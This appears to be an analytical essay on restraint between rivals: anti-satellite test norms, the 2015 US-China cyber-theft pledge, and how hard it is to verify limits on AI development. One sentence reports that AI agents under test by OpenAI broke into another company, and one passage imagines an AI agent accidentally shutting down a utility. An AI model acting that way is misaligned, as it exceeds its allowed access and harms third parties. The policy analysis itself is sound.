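Congress best explains American restraint, at least from 1985 to 1988. The president wanted the option to test, but the law barred testing as long as Moscow also refrained. That condition is unusually good evidence that restraint depended on the rival's conduct, and Andropov's promise had a similar one. Each side had the means to test, and each would have noticed a destructive test by the other. The answers to the three questions that separate a tacit bargain from a coincidence therefore mostly point to a bargain in these years, although both conditions were public, which makes the arrangement closer to an exchange of unilateral steps.

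The United States destroyed a satellite in a test in September 1985, but the Soviet Union continued to refrain from testing. It may have forgiven the American test, as Eisenhower forgave Soviet nuclear tests in November 1958, or it may have lost interest in a weapon that kept missing. If it had lost interest, only Congress was making its restraint conditional on the other side's.

After 1991 the United States and Russia had little left to bargain over. Russia was short of money, and the United States had no anti-satellite programme to restrain and no rival whose satellites were worth attacking. Tacit restraint therefore seems to explain perhaps three to five of the 21 years between the American and Chinese tests. For the rest of that time, the United States and Russia seem to have had little reason to test.

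### China breaks the gap

China had made no promise of restraint in the 1980s and had no anti-satellite weapon to give up. It later developed one and tested it in steps, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). A missile flew without a known target in July 2005, and another passed near a satellite in February 2006. On 11 January 2007 a third hit FengYun-1C, an ageing Chinese weather satellite, at a height of 865 kilometres. The collision created more trackable debris than all the Soviet tests combined.

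Three other countries' tests followed over the next 15 years.

| Test | Satellite destroyed | Trackable debris |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | FengYun-1C | 3,536 pieces |
| United States, February 2008 | USA 193 | about 175 |
| India, March 2019 | Microsat-R | about 60 in NASA's first count |
| Russia, November 2021 | Cosmos 1408 | more than 1,500 |

The United States said it shot down USA 193, a failed spy satellite, because the satellite's fuel tank might hurt someone on the ground. Whatever the reason, the shot showed how easily a missile-defence system can be used as an anti-satellite weapon. The Navy used a ship's missile-defence interceptor, had to change only the software, and could have fired the interceptor from any of 21 ships. A week earlier, China and Russia had proposed a treaty against weapons in space.

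The reaction to China's 2007 test shows that something like a norm existed or was forming. Weeden argued in The Space Review that information released by the United States did much to provoke international anger, and that this criticism and the American satellite shootdown in 2008 arguably changed how China tested. By 2013 China had destroyed a target in at least three tests, but only the 2007 test left long-lived debris. The United States and India also chose low targets, so most of the fragments fell out of orbit quickly.

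The working rule after 2007 thus seems to have been that a state could destroy targets as long as the debris came down soon. Schelling thought limits of this kind were weak because they are a matter of degree. Each country could decide for itself how high was too high and how many years was too long, as Russia did in its November 2021 test.

Seven people on the International Space Station, including Russians, sheltered in their capsules after Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408. US Space Command expected the debris to stay in orbit for years and possibly decades, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*. The Russian foreign ministry said the debris posed no threat. Early the next year, the fragments caused surges of close approaches to working satellites, in some cases tens of thousands in a week, according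 to eoPortal's *Orbital Debris*.

It is not surprising that a new entrant, China, ended the pause in testing. The United States and the Soviet Union had learned what they needed from their own tests before they stopped. China had not, and neither had India, which would have found a rule agreed by the other three as unattractive as China would have found one agreed by the first two. Restraint between the United States and China on AI would have the same weakness if a third country's laboratories caught up.

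### The pledge of 2022

In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, and asked other countries to promise the same. By early December, nine had done so, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022): Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France.

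On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to commit not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests (voting record of *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Harris said that the vote was "helping establish this as an international norm for space". China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites, only the United States has made this commitment.

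By October 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). The Lowy Institute still put the number at about three dozen in October 2026, but it relied on the foundation's earlier work. Almost none of these countries has ever had such a weapon, so their pledges require them to give up nothing and only add to the number of governments likely to protest a breach.

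The American promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests is an attempt to build a norm, not tacit restraint. Harris attached no condition about China or Russia, and Washington has kept the promise while both refuse to join. Its strength is that the line is clear. Ruling out all such tests avoids arguments about how high a test may be or how many years its debris may stay in orbit. Most proposals for space run into trouble over definitions, because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it, but a test that breaks a satellite into 1,500 pieces is easy to recognise.

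The Federation of American Scientists thinks the United States gave up very little with its promise. A country can check its weapon with missile-defence tests and simulations, and its rivals already know what its interceptors can do. On this view, Washington would almost certainly not have made the promise if it had doubted that it could disrupt an enemy's satellites in a war. A military planner might reply that a weapon nobody has fired at a real target is hard to trust. That is a fair objection, but it is weaker for the United States, which hit a satellite in 2008. The commitment was shallow, much like the SALT II ceiling, which was above what the United States planned to build.

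Beijing and Moscow object that the pledge does not cover weapons in orbit. They want a treaty banning them, and point to Golden Dome, the American plan for missile defences that include interceptors in space. Washington replies that bans on technologies are unworkable and prefers voluntary rules of behaviour. The Lowy Institute seems right that each side offers a binding rule only where it gives up little that it values.

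The United States has not made its own pledge binding, so any president can drop it. Two members of Congress introduced resolutions in December 2022 that backed the UN vote, but both lapsed. At the UN in July 2026, American diplomats listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the pledge was not among them.

### What the norm leaves alone

The pledge covers only tests that destroy a satellite with a missile that does not enter orbit. It would not have covered any Soviet test between 1968 and 1982, because those interceptors went into orbit first. The Federation of American Scientists suggests extending the commitment to all tests that create debris, which would close that gap.

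No country has promised not to own anti-satellite weapons, and the Secure World Foundation's 2026 report covers programmes in 13 countries. The United States does not openly field a missile built only for attacking satellites, but it has interceptors that could do it. Russia has Nudol, which US intelligence thinks destroyed Cosmos 1408, and China has several missiles that could reach low orbits. According to a Chinese military magazine, one of these, the HQ-29, can hit targets at 2,000 kilometres. Missiles that can destroy satellites can also be used for missile defence, so a rule against possession would have to cover both. Few governments with missile defences would accept such a rule, and it would be much harder to check than a rule against making debris.

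The norm does not cover close approaches either. American surveillance satellites have flown near three Chinese ones, according to Samson and Brett's *The Counterspace Surge* (2026), and Russian satellites have shadowed American spy satellites. In 2017 and again in 2020, a Russian satellite released an object at high speed, in the second case at about 700 kilometres an hour. Washington called that a weapons test, and it left no cloud of debris. In April 2026 the head of US Space Command said that Russia was now fielding operational weapons of this type, according to Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026). An expert told the Los Angeles Times that outsiders can see where a satellite is, but that it is much harder to tell what it is for (*There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing*, 2026).

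Jamming is common. Iran disrupted Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, during protests in January 2026, and Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war in Ukraine up to March 2025. But they also find that only non-destructive means are being used in active conflicts, and no state has ever fired a direct-ascent weapon at another state's satellite. This restraint is more impressive than restraint in testing, because Starlink has been very useful to Ukraine and Russia has the means to attack satellites in low orbit. Russia most likely holds back because it fears the American response. Jamming is also cheaper and easier to deny than destroying a satellite, and Russia can stop it at any time.

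Even that restraint may not last. German media reported in late November that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a satellite with a nuclear weapon on board, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. Russia denied a similar American claim in 2024. Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit would breach the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Using the weapon could cripple whole satellite networks, whoever owned them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes serious Russian thinking about denying low orbit to everyone in a nuclear war. The prospect of shared damage restrains a government only if it minds its own losses, and Russia may come to think it would lose less than the United States.

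Events in autumn 2026 tested the limits of the norm. In September, US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink disclosed that the United States had weapons in orbit, without saying what they were. In late October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*), China tested a weapon in low orbit that could attack satellites with a missile or projectile. Two of the report's four anonymous sources said the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, point out that a state can fire a projectile in orbit without hitting anything.

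Anyone could find evidence of China's 2007 test in a public catalogue, but the public learned of this test about a month later, from anonymous officials. The Pentagon said that China was developing capabilities that threatened American security, and added that the United States had weapons in space too. Trump told reporters that the United States was "also testing a lot of things in space" and did not accuse China of breaking any rule.

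## The 2015 US–China understanding on cyber theft

The United States and China have tried informal restraint with each other once. On 25 September 2015, after talks in Washington, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each announced that his government would not steal companies' secrets by hacking. This was an informal understanding rather than tacit restraint, because they put the promise into words but signed no treaty. It seems to have held for about two years at best.

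### What the two presidents promised

At their 2015 news conference, Obama said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for "commercial advantage" (Obama administration, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Xi, speaking through an interpreter, said that neither would "engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual properties", without mentioning commercial advantage. Wu and Zhang (2015) also gave the broader version in China Daily's *Xi, Obama take aim at cybertheft*, reporting that both sides had agreed not to conduct or support cybertheft. The White House fact sheet, excerpted in the law firm Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, has the narrower version, which bans theft meant to give companies or industries a competitive advantage.

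Washington judged cyber theft by its purpose. It thought it acceptable for a government to break into a foreign company's network for national security, but not to pass the company's secrets to a competitor at home. Under the understanding, each government could therefore go on spying on the other's officials, armed forces and weapons makers. Because the promise covered only theft, each could also break into the other's power grids and ports to prepare attacks for a future war.

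Obama added that the US government did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain. If that was true, the United States gave up nothing for China to reciprocate. Xi could instead hope for relief from American punishment. This makes China's pledge more like Germany's withdrawal of the saw-toothed bayonet than a bargain in which each side holds back because the other does.

The two governments also set up a twice-yearly high-level dialogue to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. They created no process for judging whether either side had broken its promise on theft.

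### The pressure that came first

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, blamed a unit of the Chinese army for years of thefts from companies. China denied it. The American government tried to build on the disclosure, but within months Edward Snowden leaked documents on its own surveillance, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the Americans hypocrites.

Washington then began to prosecute individuals. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking, according to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). That August it charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of data on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. He later pleaded guilty.

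In April 2015 Obama gave his government the power to freeze the property of foreign hackers and of companies involved in serious attacks. By September newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese individuals and companies. On 16 September he called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop". Nine days later he and Xi announced their understanding. *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015) reports that Obama still warned he might sanction hackers who persisted, and said the question now was "are words followed by actions?"

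### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on that question came from FireEye in June 2016. The company used its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and data from its security products to review 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 cases between early 2013 and mid-2016 in which these groups broke into a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

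FireEye's monthly count of intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but from September 2015 to June 2016 it saw only 13 breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke, so their pledge cannot have started it. FireEye did see another drop just before Xi's visit, and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

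The counts have several weaknesses.

- FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, and it acknowledged that its view varied from region to region.
- Victims often discover a break-in months or years later, so the latest figures might rise. The blog emptywheel made this point, and also complained that FireEye gave no detail on where the fall had occurred. Late discovery could exaggerate the drop in 2016, but it is a poorer explanation for a decline that was already two years old.
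- The monthly figures are for active intrusions. With 262 cases in all and more than 70 active in a single month, FireEye probably counted a long intrusion in every month it lasted. If so, the number would also fall when victims got better at throwing hackers out.
- The total includes spying on governments and armed forces, which the pledge permitted. A fall in all intrusions is only indirect evidence about commercial theft.

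FireEye's financial results partly support the decline it reported. The company sold protection against the hackers it was counting, so it had no obvious reason to invent a decline. In 2016 it cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $780–810 million to $716–728 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016). It said that its investigations of break-ins had become smaller and shorter. But a company that has missed its targets has a motive to blame an outside cause, so this is only supporting evidence.

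Private security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016). But a senior American official, quoted in a longer version of the story on NDTV, was not ready to say that it was complying fully.

### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye gave three causes: Xi's military and political reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. Kevin Mandia, who ran the company, said all three had contributed. The timing helps a little in distinguishing their effects.

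Xi put the army's hackers under a new force on 31 December 2015, long after the decline had begun, so that reorganisation cannot have started it either. He had taken personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014, which fits the timing better. Centralising control over hackers may reduce their number and limit them to work the leader wants.

His campaign against corruption, which began in early 2013, may have worked in a similar way. FireEye expected it to reduce the private use of state resources. If some officers had been stealing secrets on the side, the campaign would have cut commercial theft without any concession to the United States. FireEye offered no direct evidence that this was common.

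Better concealment could have lowered the number of detected intrusions even if the actual number had not fallen. One group replaced its usual tools after a report exposed them in late 2014. But another used the same tools and servers against chemical companies from mid-2014 until June 2016, and FireEye found no coordinated change in methods. This suggests that most groups did not get better at hiding at the same time. The evidence can't rule out hidden groups, since a group that hid well enough would not have appeared in the data.

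American pressure fits the timing best, because the decline began around the May 2014 indictments. Exposure had begun a year earlier and had no such quick effect. Still, this is a single coincidence in one data series. Most likely, American pressure and Xi's own reforms brought the intrusions down, and the pledge then encouraged China to keep them down for a while. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about shallow agreements applies here, since China promised to stop something it was already cutting back.

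### The breach that Washington announced in 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still hacking American companies to steal their trade secrets. Trade officials were building a legal case for tariffs at the time, which gave them a strong incentive to stress Chinese misconduct. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), had less incentive to do so, but in November he said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. He also said that China's behaviour had worsened over the previous year.

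In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. It said that their group had broken into companies that run computer systems for other firms, had used that access to reach the customers, and had continued the campaign into 2018. American officials said that this violated the 2015 promise. Another case that autumn, over the theft of aircraft engine designs, is weaker evidence of a breach because prosecutors dated the hacking to between 2010 and May 2015, before Xi made the promise.

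Nobody outside the two governments can say how much commercial theft resumed. FireEye's comparable figures stop in mid-2016, and an indictment describes one campaign without showing how many others there were. On the public evidence, China probably stole less than in 2013 but still committed commercial theft, which Xi had said it would not do.

### Power grids and telephone networks

In the 2020s the main American complaints shifted to intrusions that the pledge did not cover, including two Chinese campaigns that American officials and security companies call Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

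Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies and gained access to officials' text messages and calls, according to SC Media. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links the group to China's Ministry of State Security. However damaging, this was one government spying on another, which Obama had been careful not to forbid.

Volt Typhoon is more alarming because its targets include water, power and transport systems. US authorities found that its hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, often using legitimate tools already on the victims' machines, according to the article *FBI* in Slovenske novice. The FBI's director told Congress that China was preparing to cause serious harm if a conflict broke out. China's foreign ministry called the accusations extremely irresponsible and accused the United States of carrying out attacks itself.

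In December 2024 the two governments discussed these campaigns at a secret meeting in Geneva. The only public account comes from a Wall Street Journal report with anonymous sources. The Chinese officials' remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to SecurityWeek, but the Americans took them as an admission and a warning against supporting Taiwan. The remarks startled the Americans because Beijing had previously blamed a criminal group for Volt Typhoon or accused Washington in return, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

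China has also made detailed accusations. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacks during the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. Outsiders have no good way to check either claim, but Donald Trump does not dispute that the United States carries out cyberattacks on China. In May 2026 he raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, who responded by raising American ones. "You know, what they do, we do too," Trump told reporters afterwards, according to NDTV's *We Spy Like Hell On Them* (2026).

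Chinese intrusions have continued through 2026. In August, US authorities disrupted a long-running campaign that had used hacked household devices against federal agencies and key industries (Jones 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). In October, researchers at the telecoms company Lumen described a second network, which Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its most sensitive break-ins. Sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta 2026) said Energy Department facilities and utilities were among those affected.

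### Why the pledge did not last

The line between commercial and security spying was hard to apply from the start. FireEye often saw groups go after data, such as navigation technology, that could serve an army or an industry equally well. It could not tell which purpose the spying served without knowing who used the data afterwards. Su Bin's case is similarly ambiguous, since military aircraft designs are valuable to both a defence ministry and an aircraft manufacturer. An analyst told The Cipher Brief that the big South Korean and Japanese conglomerates raise the same problem because they make both civilian and military goods.

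The line has become even harder to apply to technology that both governments consider strategic. The CIA has said that Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology are legitimate targets, according to Digi24's *Trump, Xi și miza Nvidia*, which reports a New York Times analysis. An American official would say that the CIA does not pass what it learns to Nvidia, but Beijing has little reason to believe that or to care. A Chinese agency that broke into OpenAI could likewise say that it was studying a military threat, and would be partly right. The 2015 wording would therefore do little to stop either government from stealing frontier AI models. Washington also accuses Chinese companies of copying them by other means.

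Trump has since made the distinction even less clear. Obama had insisted that the United States did not steal for profit. In May 2026, after complaining again that the Chinese "steal this, they steal that", Trump told Fox News, "We do it to them, too!", according to Inquisitr's *Trump Drops Bombshell Confession on China Spying During Three Day Visit* (2026). He may not have been thinking of trade secrets, but a Chinese diplomat could quote him whenever an American raised the subject.

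Another obstacle was attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. FireEye says it never finds conclusive proof and relies on clues such as a group's tools, the language settings in its software, its working hours and its choice of victims, any of which a careful attacker could fake. Even when the clues point to China, they may not point to the government. The 72 groups FireEye studied probably included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye doubted that the state directed them all equally.

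Each president promised only that his government would not "knowingly" support theft. To show that China had broken the promise, Washington had to prove who had broken in, that the Chinese state had backed them, and that the purpose was commercial. A destructive satellite test is much easier to attribute to a government. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted that. The point was reasonable, but it also gave Beijing a ready answer to any accusation.

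Slow attribution alone would not have ended restraint. With the payoffs in the earlier table, restraint can last under Fearon's condition even if cheating goes unpunished for five years, provided the government tempted to cheat discounts the future by less than about 23 per cent a year. Those payoffs are invented, and an American president may well be less patient than that. But the condition also requires the eventual response to impose a substantial penalty on the cheater, and the American responses did not.

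The men charged in 2018 were in China, which does not extradite its citizens. When American authorities took down one of Volt Typhoon's networks in December 2023, the group stepped up its use of a replacement it had already begun building, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). That replacement came to include more than 27 types of hacked device. The threat of broad sanctions seemed to work better in 2015, but it is hard to make a threat that large each time a company finds an intruder.

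Since then Washington has become less willing to penalize Beijing. In 2023 the Biden administration's protest over a Chinese spy balloon froze official contacts for months. Trump, by contrast, plays such incidents down, and the former CIA analyst Dennis Wilder thinks this assures Beijing that the political consequences of spying will be easy to manage. Before the May 2026 summit, the White House reportedly told agencies to avoid unnecessary confrontations with China, according to Latin Times' *Trump Acknowledges U.S. Cyber Operations Against China*. By November there was more to protect, because the two sides had extended their trade truce into the following year, according to The Straits Times' *Spy scandal and midterm defeat heat up Trump's Asia visit* (2026).

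The trade war probably did not break the pledge, because Joyce dated the worsening to before the first tariffs took effect in July 2018. But it may have removed a reason for China to return to the pledge. Washington justified its tariffs partly by Chinese hacking, but also by China's industrial policy and its pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, so Beijing could not expect to escape the tariffs by giving up hacking alone.

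### The limit that nobody wrote down

A different restraint between the two countries has lasted longer. Neither is publicly known to have used hacking to cause serious physical damage in the other. According to Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025), Volt Typhoon had disrupted nothing by April 2025 and had only positioned itself to do so later. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) described the same quiet access in October 2026, when shutdowns were still only feared. The limit isn't universal. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015.

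Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American strategists, argued in 2018 that networks keep rival states in constant contact, so a state is always competing and cannot deter hackers simply by threatening to respond later. Through this contact, they say, governments have reached a tacit understanding to compete hard but stay below the level of an armed attack. They call this "agreed competition", adapting the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "agreed battle". They think the finer limits of that competition are still unsettled, and that the United States should shape them through tacit bargaining, by continually opposing a rival's hackers in the hackers' own networks so that the rival learns which acts meet resistance.

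Schelling's theory fits the 2015 understanding and its aftermath fairly well. The detailed promise not to steal for commercial advantage eroded, but a simple limit on destructive attacks survived without any promise. That limit is conspicuous, since the victims of a blackout cannot fail to notice it.

The remedy is risky because an American team inside a Chinese network to watch hackers looks much like one preparing an attack, and Beijing could easily misread the message. A simpler explanation for the restraint is that China is saving its hidden footholds in water systems for a war, since using one reveals it and China would gain little by giving one up in peacetime. In that case, China would behave the same way whatever the United States did.

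Restraint of that kind does not depend on the rival showing the same restraint. The Geneva remarks come closest to stating China's conditions, and the Americans understood them to be about US support for Taiwan, not American hacking. US intelligence officials believe the access is meant for swift, destructive attacks in a future conflict, according to The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks*. The limit may therefore last only as long as peace over Taiwan does. There is also a little evidence of a real bargain. When an interviewer asked Trump in November 2025 about Chinese intrusions into American power and water systems, he answered that the United States did the same to China. If both have such access, each has reason to fear the other's retaliation.

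The limit also depends on a government deciding when to cause damage. An AI agent sent into a utility's network to collect information could shut something down by mistake, and the victims would see only the damage. The new channel for AI incidents would help only if the victims believed a government whose hackers had been hiding in their power grid for years.

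## What each side can see of the other's AI work

A laboratory could cross most of the lines proposed for AI without anyone outside noticing, whereas a blackout is obvious. To observe a breach, a rival must be able to see the act and distinguish it from innocent activity early enough to respond.

The battleships of the 1920s took years to build, usually in the open, and looked nothing like cargo ships. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the British Admiralty thought inspectors "clearly unnecessary" for counting them, and the great powers limited battleships without any inspections. With AI, outsiders can see the large buildings needed to house the chips, but not what the chips are doing.

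### Data centres and power plants

American and Chinese analysts can photograph each other's data centres from orbit without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that this works for data centres as small as about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit for measuring the computing power of other chips.

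A 10-megawatt data centre can be identified by its cooling. The building covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have even one. A site with 1,000 H100s, however, can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. A public catalogue that combines satellite images with permits and company documents has located 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It covers only the largest sites, so a wider search would find more.

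Electricity use is a weaker clue. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 megawatts day and night, and a foreign government would need the utility's records to compare them. A state could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

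*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could secretly train a model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Its rivals would have the best chance of noticing during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

Satellite images also give the most warning during construction. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build at a gigawatt is 12 months. A rival that photographs the site every week should know months ahead that new capacity is coming, but it will not know what the owner intends to do with it.

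### Counting chips

Sales records cover far more chips than photographs do. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, though not always to a building. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a very loose upper bound on the size of a secret cluster, since a cluster a tenth as large could train a frontier model.

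Smuggling makes the number of chips in China much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute. The range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirteen clusters of 100,000. Some of the evidence comes from trade with Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024–25, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports.

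Independent methods sometimes agree. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computers, and at about 2.8 million by estimating how much computing Chinese companies need. The match is less reassuring than it looks because the second method involves a good deal of guesswork, as its author admits. In the shipment count, ChinaTalk is least sure about older chips such as the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the export controls of October 2022.

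American figures can be wrong too. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered a bookkeeping error involving Oracle's chips and cut its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. The error was larger than its median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a 5 per cent error will amount to more computing power each year.

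### Released models, researchers and spies

Chinese laboratories often publish their models' weights, so an American agency can download a model such as Kimi K3 and test it indefinitely. Beijing can usually buy access to American models but cannot inspect their weights. When Washington keeps a model off the market, as it did for weeks with Mythos and Fable, outsiders in China cannot buy access either. Holding back a release may be a form of restraint, but it also prevents the other side from testing what the model can do.

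Comparisons of released models give the best public measure of who is ahead. Finke cites one that puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, while Bessent's figure was three to six months. Papers and model reports sometimes allow a rough estimate of training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, but has confident estimates for only some models. These comparisons and estimates depend on what developers choose to publish, and when.

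Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that hiring could reveal a secret programme, because few people can advance the frontier and a government might struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. This is plausible, but he gives no example of it happening and no estimate of how often hiring would expose a programme. A company could also move its own staff onto a secret project without hiring anyone.

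Of these sources, only espionage could reach inside a laboratory. Spies can also track spending. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (2024) across many small sites would cost roughly $441 million. Investigators might notice purchases on that scale, but the paper warns that no single method would be enough against a determined state.

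Governments do not publish how often their intelligence is wrong, but US intelligence on Iraq erred in both directions. The United States missed much of Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and learned of most of his biological weapons programme only when his son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. By 2002 it had overcorrected and concluded, almost entirely on assumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons it no longer had.

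### What stays hidden

Neither government can see models that the other's companies keep in-house. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a developer could delay the effects outsiders might notice by using a forbidden model only for its own research. The public learned about OpenAI's July tests because the agents being tested broke into another company.

Better algorithms are just as hard to see, and they make the evidence from buildings less useful. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 10,000 H100s, which require a site large enough for analysts to find. At the slow rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with 1,000 H100s about two years from now. At the fast rate, this would be possible in about seven months.

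Outsiders also have no way to measure how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems do, because running a model to design experiments uses the same chips as running it to answer customers. Barnett adds that a model able to automate AI research could improve algorithms quickly without a new training run. No one can prove that a model no longer exists, since the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

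The same difficulty applies to a whole cluster's work. Arms control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. When the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, inspectors told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say that AI has no equivalent. Nobody has an instrument that can measure what harm a model might do.

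### How visible a breach of each line would be

| Line | Can a rival see a breach? | Tell it from innocent activity? | See it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on training compute | Large sites, yes; the run itself, no | Rarely, from outside | Months of warning of a new site, little or none of a run |
| No AI research without human direction | No | No | Only if later models improve suddenly |
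| No AI part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | No | No | Perhaps only in a war |

Of the three lines, the compute ceiling is by far the easiest for the other side to observe, although it was a poor focal point. The nuclear rule was the clearest, but a breach would be software inside some of the most secret facilities either country has. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces through AI-assisted command systems includes nuclear command and control among its priorities. Beijing can read that strategy but cannot learn from it what the software recommends to officers or how often they overrule it.

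The nuclear rule may still be easier to keep, because neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. A state needs to watch its rival less closely when the rival is less tempted to break the rule.

### Why openness can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman build their theory of arms control on that relationship. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another would respond with a build-up of its own or a war. A deal that relies only on the second state's own intelligence can hold if

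δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a round that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding a race or war, G is what the cheater gains by arming successfully instead of being caught, and k is the cost of a round of arming. The left side is the most the cheater could expect to lose, and the right side is the cheater's temptation to arm.

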